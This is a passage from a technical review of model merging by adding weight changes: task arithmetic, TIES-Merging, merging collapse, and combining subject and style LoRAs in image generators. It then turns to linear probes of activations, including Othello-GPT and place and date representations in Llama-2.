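Weight disentanglement is by definition equivalent to task arithmetic working exactly, so calling it necessary adds little and doesn't explain why pretraining produces it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues partly explain this for f_lin, where fine-tuning can only combine a fixed set of output patterns determined by the gradients at θ₀. In CLIP, the patterns used for satellite images were much stronger on those images than on images of cars. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a more general cause, that a model uses different internal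 features for different tasks. It proves that this separation is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes certain weight vectors orthogonal. A training penalty that encourages such orthogonality improved several merging methods.

*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* avoids f_lin because it takes more computation and because linearity does not ensure disentanglement. It changes only weights whose changes have little effect on the outputs across many tasks. All of this work assumes that different tasks have different inputs, which is not true when, for example, a subject LoRA and a style LoRA act on the same picture.

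### Additivity and linear mode connectivity

The weights θ₀, θ_A, θ_B and θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B are the corners of a parallelogram. LMC and cross-task linearity both concern the diagonal from θ_A to θ_B, while adding both task vectors at full strength gives the corner opposite θ₀. The middle of the diagonal is θ₀ + ½(τ_A + τ_B), so averaging two fine-tuned models, as in model soups, is the same as adding their task vectors with α = ½. Despite this overlap, neither additivity nor LMC guarantees the other.

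Two networks can be linearly mode connected even when the effects of their weight changes don't add. Suppose a network with weights (a, b) outputs (a + b)² for every input, and the correct output is always 1. From θ₀ = (0, 0), one run reaches (1, 0) and another reaches (0, 1). Every point on the line between them has a + b = 1, so the loss there is zero. Each change alone raises the output by 1, but adding both gives (1, 1), where the output is 4.

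Now suppose the network outputs a² for one kind of input and b² for another, and should output 1 for both. Start at (−1, −1), with one task vector that adds 2 to a and another that adds 2 to b. Each vector affects only one kind of input, so the network is perfectly disentangled, and adding both gives the solution (1, 1). But halfway between the solutions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), where every output is 0 and the squared error is 1. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues make the more general point that disentangled task vectors do not affect one another's outputs, but a single vector can still perform badly at some value of α.

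Partly for this reason, the theory of LMC does not fully account for merging models from different tasks, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*.

### Interference and TIES-Merging

When weight disentanglement fails, adding one task's vector reduces performance on another task. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measured this by adding the vectors of other tasks at full strength to a model fine-tuned on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The model's accuracy on SVHN fell to 41.0%. The paper then adapted each vector before adding it, to keep its effect on its own task while preserving the pretrained model's predictions on other tasks. This training objective is close to the definition of weight disentanglement. With the adapted vectors, accuracy on SVHN was 94.9%.

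*TIES-Merging*, a widely used method from 2023, works on finished task vectors and needs no further training. It assumes that interference comes mainly from small, unimportant changes and from vectors that push the same weight in opposite directions. It has four steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, typically the top 20% by absolute value, and setting the others to zero.
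2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries from all the vectors, and choose the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero entries that have the chosen sign.
4. Multiply the result by a strength λ and add it to θ₀.

Here is the method applied to three vectors with four weights each, keeping the two largest entries of each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
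| τ_A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| τ_B | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| τ_C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

For weight 1, trimming keeps all three entries and their total is positive, so the method drops −0.3 and averages 0.8 and 0.6. For weight 3, trimming keeps only τ_A's entry, −0.6. A plain average would have reduced that change to −0.1, because the other two tasks made small changes in the opposite direction.

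*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested the steps separately on four specialized versions of one model. Trimming alone kept 31% of the specialists' gains on average, and choosing signs without trimming kept 59%. The best version of the full method, which used λ = 1.5, kept 76%. The same procedure with λ = 0.5 kept only 36%, so the strength of the merged vector can matter as much as the method used to build it.

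TIES-Merging also can't remove every kind of interference. In the network y = ab, the two task vectors change different weights and both changes are positive, so there is no sign conflict to resolve. The effects still interact because the network multiplies the two weights.

### Longer training, more tasks and larger models

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that fine-tuning beyond a certain point can improve individual models but make the merged model worse. Vision models fine-tuned for 256 steps had an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 90.0% after 2,048 steps, but merging the 256-step models with task arithmetic or TIES-Merging gave about 3% higher accuracy. Versions of T5 with 220 million to 3 billion parameters also merged best after an intermediate amount of training.

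Crisostomi explains this through gradients. Suppose fine-tuning uses the whole dataset for each step. After one step of size η, the vector for task t is −η∇L_t(θ₀), and the sum of such vectors is exactly the step that training on all the tasks together would have taken. After two steps it is approximately

τ_t ≈ −2η∇L_t(θ₀) + η²H_t∇L_t(θ₀)

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of task t's loss. Joint training would also produce terms of the form η²H_s∇L_t for every pair of different tasks s and t. These terms describe how learning one task changes the gradient for another, and separate training runs have no way to include them. The omission matters more as the runs get longer. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a bound on the merged model's error. More steps improve the fit to the training data, but they also make the merged weights more sensitive to which examples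 that data happened to contain, so performance should first rise and then fall.

Adding more tasks usually makes each one harder to preserve, as the drop from 98.9% to 91.2% in the original experiments suggests. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) derives an upper limit on what merging can achieve, and argues that merging more models quickly uses up the useful space in the weights.

Merging language models can severely reduce their performance on some tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned models on eight language-understanding tasks and merged all eight. With task arithmetic, the scores of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 97.1% to 95.2% on sentiment, from 88.7% to 62.4% on recognizing duplicate questions, and from 84.5% to 11.3% on WNLI, a test of interpreting pronouns. WNLI has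 only 71 validation examples, but 11.3% on a yes-or-no task is far below guessing. They also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRAs for another language model, and in two thirds of the groups at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance.

The choice of tasks to merge had a large effect on the losses, but the choice among five merging methods had no detectable effect. Cao and colleagues then merged every pair of the eight 3-billion-parameter models to find out what predicts failure. Neither the share of weights with conflicting signs nor the angle between task vectors correlated significantly with the loss for any method. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations correlated significantly with the loss for every method except one that randomly drops entries. With only 28 pairs, the analysis could have missed a weak effect of sign conflicts, but these results give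 little support to the assumption behind TIES-Merging, which did worse than plain averaging in several of the models.

Cao and colleagues also prove that if two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 away from those of one of them, even if every average of the models has low loss. This follows from the triangle inequality. But the theorem is about matching every original model on every input, and a good merged model only has to match each one on its own task. With perfect weight disentanglement, Δ could be large without doing any harm. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than the measured correlation that differences in activations matter.

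It is less clear whether additivity improves with model size. In the CLIP experiments, the share of single-task accuracy retained after addition rose from 76.5% in ViT-B/32 to 88.8% in ViT-L/14. In Qwen2.5, Cao and colleagues found average losses of 13.6%, 17.0% and 19.1% for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the losses varied too much between tasks to show a clear trend.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, conclude that larger models are easier to merge. They evaluated 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, combining up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming. The average loss closely followed the formula

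L = L_∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

where N is the size of the model, k is the number of specialists, and b is a small constant. Most of the improvement came early, with about 90% of it by the sixth specialist, and the differences between merging methods nearly vanished in large merges. The 1/k term arises because averaging k task vectors divides their random variation by k, which lowers the loss when it curves upward.

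With nine specialists, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. Larger models have lower loss even before merging, so this drop does not show that their task vectors interfere less. Needing fewer specialists to get most of the benefit would be better evidence of that, but models of nearly every size needed five or six. Wang and colleagues also divided the combined vector by the number of specialists, so they tested averaging rather than addition at full strength.

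Their finding that adding specialists helps is compatible with the drops in performance that other studies found. They averaged the loss over all nine domains, while Cao and colleagues compared each merged model with a specialist on that specialist's own task. A ninth specialist can improve the average while making the merged model slightly worse in the other eight domains.

### One task in different models

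Task vectors from different pretrained models are not comparable, since the models may not have the same number of weights. But fine-tuning may still have similar effects on their outputs. Park and Cho compared these effects in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (October 2026), using six vision–language models, each fine-tuned on eight tasks. For each image and text prompt, they measured how much fine-tuning changed the cosine similarity between the two encodings. They put these changes in a table with one row per image and one column per prompt, whatever the model's architecture. If the similarity between a picture of a 7 and the prompt for "7" rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the entry for that pair would be 0.10.

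For different models fine-tuned on the same task, these tables had a mean cosine similarity of 0.47. For one model fine-tuned on different tasks, the mean was 0.23. The task therefore seems to determine the change more than the model does, though not in every case. Within one model, two satellite-image tasks had a similarity of 0.57, while the car-model and scene tasks had a similarity of −0.15.

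A similarity of 0.47 is far from complete agreement. If each table is the sum of a part shared by all the models and an unrelated part specific to one model, the specific part must be slightly larger than the shared part. We would also expect some agreement, because any model that learns to recognize digits has to move pictures of a 7 closer to the prompt for "7".

The common part is still large enough to be useful. Park and Cho used the tables to transfer tasks between models without labels. For each task, they found the matrix A that comes closest to producing the desired changes when the receiving model's image encoding v is replaced with v + αAv, then folded A into the model's last layer. Adding the matrices for two tasks, each learned by a different model, raised accuracy on those tasks by 18.1 and 11.6 points. These gains were 80% and 74% of those from tables measured on the receiving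 model itself. Random tables of the same size transferred nothing.

This method adds changes to activations. The changes add exactly because each one is a matrix applied to the same encoding. The method shows that different models' outputs change in partly similar ways when the models learn the same task, even when their weight changes have no measurable similarity. It gives no evidence that the original task vectors correspond across models.

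## Style transfer by adding weight differences

People who make pictures with AI often add task vectors. For example, they add two weight changes to an image generator's original weights, one from training it to draw a particular dog and one from training it on a watercolor style. This is a harder test of addition than combining two classifiers, because the subject and the style both have to appear in the same picture.

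### Fine-tuning an image generator on a few pictures

Most of these generators are *diffusion models*. They start from random noise and gradually remove it over about 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. To train one, engineers add noise to real pictures and adjust the network until it can predict the added noise. Fine-tuning repeats this with a few new pictures. *ZipLoRA* (Shah, Ruiz et al., 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) separately on each subject, using four or five photographs, and on each style, using a single example. Each run took 1,000 training steps.

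They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a change of the form

ΔW = BA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the *rank* r is small. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 64 stores 128,000 numbers instead of a million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a case in which LoRA fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by training 37.7 million numbers. Adding BA to W₀ after training lets the model run as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

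A LoRA is thus a task vector in compact form. Adding a subject (or "content") LoRA and a style LoRA gives

W = W₀ + w_c·B_cA_c + w_s·B_sA_s

where the strengths w_c and w_s are often both 1. One has to add the products rather than the factors, because (B_c + B_s)(A_c + A_s) also contains B_cA_s and B_sA_c, which neither training run produced.

### How a style update can disturb a subject

The simplest LoRA has rank one, so its style update can be written as b·aᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, the update adds (a·x)b to the layer's output, so a determines which inputs it affects and b determines what it adds.

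Suppose the style update is b·aᵀ with a = (1, 0), and let x be the part of the layer's input that carries the dog's identity. If x = (0, 1), then a·x = 0 and the style update adds nothing. If x = (0.6, 0.8), then a·x = 0.6 and it adds 0.6b. Suppose also that the subject update is d·cᵀ with c = (0.6, 0.8), so that it adds d for this second x. With both updates, the layer adds d + 0.6b. This does little harm if b affects only color, but the dog may become unrecognizable if b alters the shape of its head. The subject update also changes the style's output, since the style's own input (1, 0) now produces b + 0.6d instead of b.

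Some part of the layer's input must still activate the style update, or the picture wouldn't show the style. Ideally, features such as texture or the prompt's words for the style activate the update, and features that identify the dog don't affect it.

*Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair* (2024) builds a condition of this kind into training. It fixes the rows of both A matrices at right angles to each other and trains only the B matrices, which reduced visual artifacts. For a row a of one A matrix and a row c of the other, this ensures that a·c = 0, but an input x can still have a nonzero dot product with both rows. For example, if a = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), the input x = (0.6, 0.8) activates both updates.

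### Giving subject and style different weights

Shah and colleagues wanted to merge LoRAs that other people had already trained. They found that plain addition often distorted the subject or the style, and blamed matching columns of the two updates that point in similar directions. ZipLoRA multiplies every column by a learned coefficient:

ΔW = ΔW_c·diag(m_c) + ΔW_s·diag(m_s)

All the coefficients start at 1, so the merge begins as plain addition. Up to 100 gradient steps then train the merged model to match the subject LoRA on the subject's prompt and the style LoRA on the style's prompt. A penalty on |m_c·m_s| reduces the overlap between the columns the two LoRAs use. Multiplying a column by a nonzero number leaves it on the same line, so the coefficients can resolve a conflict between two columns only by shrinking one of them nearly to zero. LoRAs can tolerate this, because zeroing the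 smallest 90% of a LoRA's entries did not visibly affect the pictures.

In a study, 45 people chose ZipLoRA over plain addition in 82.7% of responses. The comparison used strengths of 1, although Shah and colleagues note that carefully searching over strengths sometimes makes plain addition work. ZipLoRA fails when the style LoRA has learned too much. For example, one style LoRA trained on a watercolor of a cliff put a cliff in the background of every stylized picture.

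Another approach is to put content and style in different layers. Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, gave one block of SDXL a different prompt from the rest, for example "tiger" instead of "bunny", and used CLIP to check which prompt the picture matched. They tested six blocks with 400 pairs of prompts. Blocks 2 and 4 had the most influence on the object, and block 5 on its color, which stood in for style. They then trained LoRAs for blocks 4 and 5 together on a single picture. The block 4 LoRA learned mainly the content and the block 5 LoRA mainly the style, so one can combine the block 4 LoRA from one picture with the block 5 LoRA from another.

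The combined changes have no weights in common, so they cannot conflict directly. Their effects can still interact, because block 5 processes block 4's output. The separation also depends on how the blocks are trained, since training them independently did not produce it.

In a second user study, 91% of responses preferred B-LoRA to ZipLoRA, although Frenkel and colleagues had to use an unofficial version of ZipLoRA. They did not compare B-LoRA with plain addition. They report that subjects recognized by color can lose their identity, because block 5 usually learns the object's color. They also report that background objects can leak into the style and that crowded scenes lose their structure. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) adds that the division into blocks is too coarse to recover how a subject looked before stylization. It instead trains both LoRAs together on one picture so that plain addition works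 afterward.

### Removing the overlap

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *NP-LoRA*, work on the input directions directly. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span all the inputs the style LoRA responds to. Their method keeps the style update whole and shrinks the part of the subject update that responds to the same inputs:

ΔW = ΔW_s + ΔW_c·(I − μ/(1 + μ)·VVᵀ)

Setting μ = 0 gives plain addition. As μ grows, the subject update's response to the style's inputs shrinks toward zero, and this limit is the *null-space projection* in the method's name. In the example, V is just the vector a, and the projection turns c from (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The table shows how strongly the subject update then responds to each input, next to measurements by Chen and colleagues on 32 pairs of real LoRAs. Their scores are cosine similarities between generated and reference pictures,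 as encoded by DINO, a vision model sensitive to visual detail.

| μ | Overlap removed | Example: response to subject's input | Example: response to style's input | Measured subject similarity | Measured style similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | one third | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 1 | half | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| ∞ | all | 0.64 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

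The projection keeps the subject update from interfering with the style, but the style update still adds 0.6b to the dog's input. Chen and colleagues tried projecting the style update instead, but this badly weakened the style.

With μ = 0.5, participants chose NP-LoRA as the best of six methods in 48.6% of cases and plain addition in 8.4%. The advantage was smaller on FLUX, another image generator, where style similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.40 and subject similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.58. The method treats each layer separately, so it cannot correct interference between layers.

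Chen and colleagues report that typically about 98% of a subject LoRA's squared size lies within the style LoRA's input directions. Two unrelated LoRAs of rank 8 would overlap by only about 0.8% in a layer with 1,000 inputs. The overlap may be this high because both training runs started from the same random A matrix, in which case it is weak evidence about subjects and styles. Oddly, subject similarity fell only to 0.39 when the projection removed nearly the whole subject update. SDXL can draw a dog from the prompt alone, which may account for much of the remaining similarity.

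### Routing and selecting updates

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSR-Merge*, keep all the updates but change how strongly each one acts on a given input. In the rank-one example, plain addition measures c·x and a·x and uses them as the strengths of d and b. The subject's input gives the measurements (1, 0.6) and the style's input gives (0.6, 1), where the ideal would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new strengths are

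strength of d = (c·x − 0.6·a·x)/0.64
strength of b = (a·x − 0.6·c·x)/0.64

These are 1 and 0 for the subject's input and 0 and 1 for the style's input, so the interference disappears. In general, the method places a matrix R between the stacked A matrices and the B matrices, and chooses R by least squares using the activations from one short prompt per LoRA. If R is the identity, the result is plain addition.

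Wei and colleagues tested this on FLUX by merging LoRAs for several subjects and asking for one of them. With nine LoRAs, similarity to the requested subject was 0.54 for plain addition and 0.67 for their method, compared with 0.74 for the subject's LoRA alone. When they asked for two to four subjects in one picture, all of them appeared in 76% of pictures with plain addition and 91% with routing. They expect worse results when the LoRAs overlap heavily in meaning. This may be because the formulas magnify measurement errors as the overlap grows. In the example, an overlap of 0.95 instead of 0.6 would mean dividing by about 0.1, which would make small errors ten times larger.

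In *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) run both LoRAs at each layer and denoising step and keep only the one that changes the layer's output more, instead of adding the updates. They also adjust the image as it forms to increase its CLIP and DINO similarity to reference images. Because they judge the results by similar scores, those scores favor their method. In their ablation, this adjustment produced most of the improvement in style and CLIP scores, while selecting between the LoRAs mainly improved the subject's DINO score.

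### How much better than plain addition?

Three of these papers report DINO similarity to the subject and CLIP similarity to the style, so their results can be set side by side. Because the pictures and settings differed between studies, only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Subject, Shah et al. | Style, Shah et al. | Subject, Chen et al. | Style, Chen et al. | Subject, Cao et al. | Style, Cao et al. |
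|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.357 | 0.702 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.430 | 0.489 |
| ZipLoRA | 0.420 | 0.699 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.357 | 0.604 |
| B-LoRA | | | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.306 | 0.580 |
| NP-LoRA | | | 0.52 | 0.59 | | |
| Selection and nudging | | | | | 0.433 | 0.630 |

Plain addition's weaknesses differ between studies. In the original ZipLoRA study, addition transferred the style well but lost some of the subject, which ZipLoRA preserved better. In the study by Cao and colleagues, addition preserved the subject better than ZipLoRA or B-LoRA did but had the weakest style. In the third study, ZipLoRA made almost no difference. Whether addition weakens the subject or the style therefore seems to depend on the particular LoRAs and their training, rather than on a general property of subjects and styles.

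Each new method does best in the tests from the paper that introduced it, which makes the corrections hard to rank. A safer conclusion is that plain addition usually produces a recognizable but unbalanced mixture.

Other researchers change the training so that less correction is needed. *Break-for-Make* (2024) trains subject and style in separate parts of the LoRA matrices, because independently trained LoRAs conflict. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) trains the style LoRA while holding a finished content LoRA fixed, and *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) assigns content and style to different layers.

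### Strength sliders

Users can also scale a LoRA by varying α in W₀ + αΔW. Shah and colleagues found that the amount of stylization changed smoothly as they raised the style's strength from 0 to 1. Frenkel and colleagues used α = 1.1 to exaggerate a style, and recommend 0.4 to 0.5 for a picture's own style block when the subject should keep its colors.

For a fixed input to a single layer, doubling α doubles what the update adds, but the effect on the final image may not be proportional. In the network y = ab from the previous section, where a = b = 1, adding 0.5 to both weights increases y by only 42% as much as adding 1 to both.

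The projection experiment measured style and subject similarity after removing different amounts of the overlap. Removing the first third produced 59% of the total gain in style similarity and 13% of the total loss in subject similarity. Both scores changed steadily, but not in proportion to the weight change. This nonlinearity might come from the scores as well as the network, since cosine similarity is not a linear measure of a picture.

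To move gradually from one style to another, we can use the weights W₀ + (1 − t)ΔW₁ + tΔW₂ and increase t from 0 to 1. These weights lie on the straight line between the two fine-tuned models, so getting usable pictures all along the line is analogous to finding a low loss barrier. It doesn't test whether both differences can be added at full strength, as in W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, so smooth transitions only partly support Millidge's remark about style transfer.

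### Changing the style of text

Changing a language model's weights can also change how it writes. For example, subtracting a task vector made GPT-2 less toxic. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) compared ways of making a model imitate a writing style. LoRA fine-tuning worked best, ahead of prompting and adjusting the model's word probabilities to match a sample of the style.

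*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) calculates the weight change without fine-tuning. It starts from a unit vector r, the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a style, and edits each matrix W that writes to the stream:

W′ = W ± α·rrᵀW

The difference W′ − W has rank one, like the style update b·aᵀ above, with b = r and a = ±αWᵀr. The edit multiplies the component of the layer's output along r by 1 ± α, so it can strengthen or remove a style that the layer already expresses, but it does nothing if the output has no component along r.

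To mix styles, the method adds their directions and applies the same formula to the sum. This is different from adding the weight changes. If r = r₁ + r₂, then

rrᵀ = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + r₁r₂ᵀ + r₂r₁ᵀ

The last two terms make each style trigger the other. If r₁ stands for formality and r₂ for warmth, a formal output also becomes warmer. So whether styles combine linearly depends on whether one adds directions in activation space or weight changes, even when the edits come from the same vectors.

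### Interference without nonlinearity

Plain addition can distort a subject even in a perfectly linear layer, so distortion alone doesn't show that the network is not linear enough. Within a single layer, the two updates always add exactly, because (ΔW_c + ΔW_s)x = ΔW_c x + ΔW_s x for every x. The unwanted 0.6b in the rank-one example arises because weight disentanglement fails, meaning that the style update changes the layer's output for an input on which it should have no effect.

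The routing results suggest that much of the interference in real generators is of this kind. With nine LoRAs, plain addition kept 72% of the similarity that a single LoRA achieves, while routing kept 90%, even though its correction to each layer is also just a matrix. The remaining gap could come from inputs too similar to separate or from nonlinear interactions between layers.

Some evidence suggests that the nonlinear interactions matter too. Instead of merging weights, one can run the generator once with each LoRA at every step and average the predicted noise. If the network's output were linear in its weights over these distances, this would give the same result as averaging the weight changes. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou, 2026) reports that earlier work found less interference from combining predictions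 than from merging weights. However, merging methods often add the updates at full strength instead of averaging them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

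## How linear probes read features from activations

Two weight updates interfere when one task's inputs also activate the other task's update, so interference depends on how a layer arranges features in its activations. Linear probes measure part of that arrangement. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced them as a general tool and compared them to thermometers, because they take measurements throughout a network without affecting it.

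### Fitting a probe

For a yes-or-no feature, the procedure is:

1. Run many inputs through a trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Label each input, for example with 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false.
3. On part of the data, find the w and b that make p = σ(w·h + b) match the labels best. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.
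4. Measure the accuracy on the remaining inputs.
5. Repeat this at other layers and compare the results.

For more than two classes, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and applies a softmax. To predict a number, such as a latitude, it outputs w·h + b directly.

Alain and Bengio fitted probes at 17 points in a ResNet-50 to predict the same ImageNet classes as the network. The probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. This somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because they averaged each channel over the whole image to keep the probes small, which left three numbers for the input and 2,048 for the last block. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

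The last block's activations contain no more information about the picture than the pixels do, since the network computes them from the pixels. Depth changes how much of that information a weighted sum can extract. Training directly rewards linear separation only at the final layer, so Alain and Bengio were surprised that it increased so steadily through the earlier layers.

### What accuracy cannot reveal about coordinates

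Suppose an invertible matrix M transforms all the activations at a layer. Any probe w for the old activations has an equivalent probe w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw for the new ones:

w′·(Mh) = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w·h

The two probes make identical predictions, so the best achievable accuracy is the same before and after the transformation.

Probe accuracy can't identify the coordinates in which a network does its own nonlinear computation. For example, let u and v be the strengths of two features, and suppose that one network has the activations (u, v) and another has (u + v, v). The probe (1, 0) recovers u from the first network, and (1, −1) recovers it equally well from the second. But the features' directions are at right angles in the first network and 45 degrees apart in the second, where u adds (1, 0) to the activations and v adds (1, 1). A ReLU applied to each coordinate would act on u and v separately in the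 first network, but on u + v and v in the second.

Separately trained networks can therefore be compared without aligning them first. Reordering neurons and rotating the residual stream are invertible linear maps, so neither affects the best accuracy. The equality is exact only for probes without regularization. *Ridge regression*, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights, can give different results after a general M, though not after a rotation or a reordering.

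### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. Its input was only the list of moves, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. This rose only to 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

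Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer, which was not much better than linear probes fitted to a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLUs had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

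Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect:

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li et al. | Lowest error, Nanda et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
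| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | | 0.4% |

To see why the labels matter, let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A disc is black exactly when st = 1. No weighted sum of s and t can separate these cases from the others, just as no weighted sum of two bits can determine whether they differ. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

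The linear probes' 20–25% error also fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the others would have an error of about 23.5%. The relative labels also suit the game because they let the same rule for legal moves apply to both players.

Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could detect which discs had just changed color, and that adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves accordingly. But the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recovered the whole board, so it may have a shortcut for nearly full boards.

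*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar probe accuracy at a given depth in models with one, four and eight layers, although the one-layer model did not use the board information to choose its moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network stores a second copy of the board. The researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and fitted a new probe, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They concluded that the representation is unique. The 33% figure is odd because always answering "empty" should score about 50%, unless they gave the three classes equal weight.

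A linear probe's accuracy can also be compared with how well the moves predict the board without working out which discs change color. Garg (2026) calls the accuracy of this simple prediction a *floor* in *How High Is 0.6?*. For black and white labels, a record of who placed each disc gives a floor of 80%, higher than the linear probe's 74%. For relative labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, so the activations must contain the results of the color changes in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

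### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether linear probes could read locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2, a family of general language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" through each model, recorded the activations at the last token, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. The last two columns give the *proximity error*, the fraction of other names whose predicted positions are closer to the true point than the predicted position of the name being tested. Random predictions would have a proximity error of 0.5.

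| Names | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

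Gurnee and Tegmark take the small difference between linear and nonlinear probes as strong evidence that the features are linear. The evidence is weaker where the nonlinear probe did worse, as with New York. With 256 hidden neurons, that probe can reproduce a linear probe, so a lower score means that it overfitted or trained poorly. A better nonlinear probe might still outperform the linear one.

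Gurnee and Tegmark also held out one country, state or borough at a time, or one century, decade or year, to test whether the geography came from the probe's training labels. A model might have a separate direction for each country but no representation of where the countries are. A probe could then predict latitude by adding 46 times "is in France" to 0 times "is in Kenya", and so on, which would put every place near the middle of its country.

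The probes still did better than chance on the omitted blocks, but the error for world places more than doubled. They tended to put an omitted country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since a hierarchy of regions larger than countries could produce the same pattern. Performance on dates fell much less.

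Place names also contain a good deal of information about location. Garg predicted coordinates from short strings of letters in the names, with an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. The Llama-2 probes explained 63% to 77% of the remaining variation. For New York, the letter strings alone reached 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.36 in the largest, so the probes provide no clear evidence that the models represent a map of the city.

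A specialized model can do much better at that scale. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe located held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 when the network had random weights.

*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to photographs of landmarks. Linear probes scored between 0.53 and 0.73 on three models trained with captions and 0.39 on a larger model trained on images alone, though the models trained with captions also trained for longer. Nonlinear probes did not score significantly higher on any model.

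The effect of depth seems to vary between studies. In Llama-2, probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which used nonlinear probes and descriptions of places, found the most precise locations in later layers.

Some of these features may also not fit a straight line. Longitudes of −180° and 180° mark the same meridian, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.93, after treating longitude as a loop. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) models Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and US places as curved shapes that extend along several directions.

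### True and false statements

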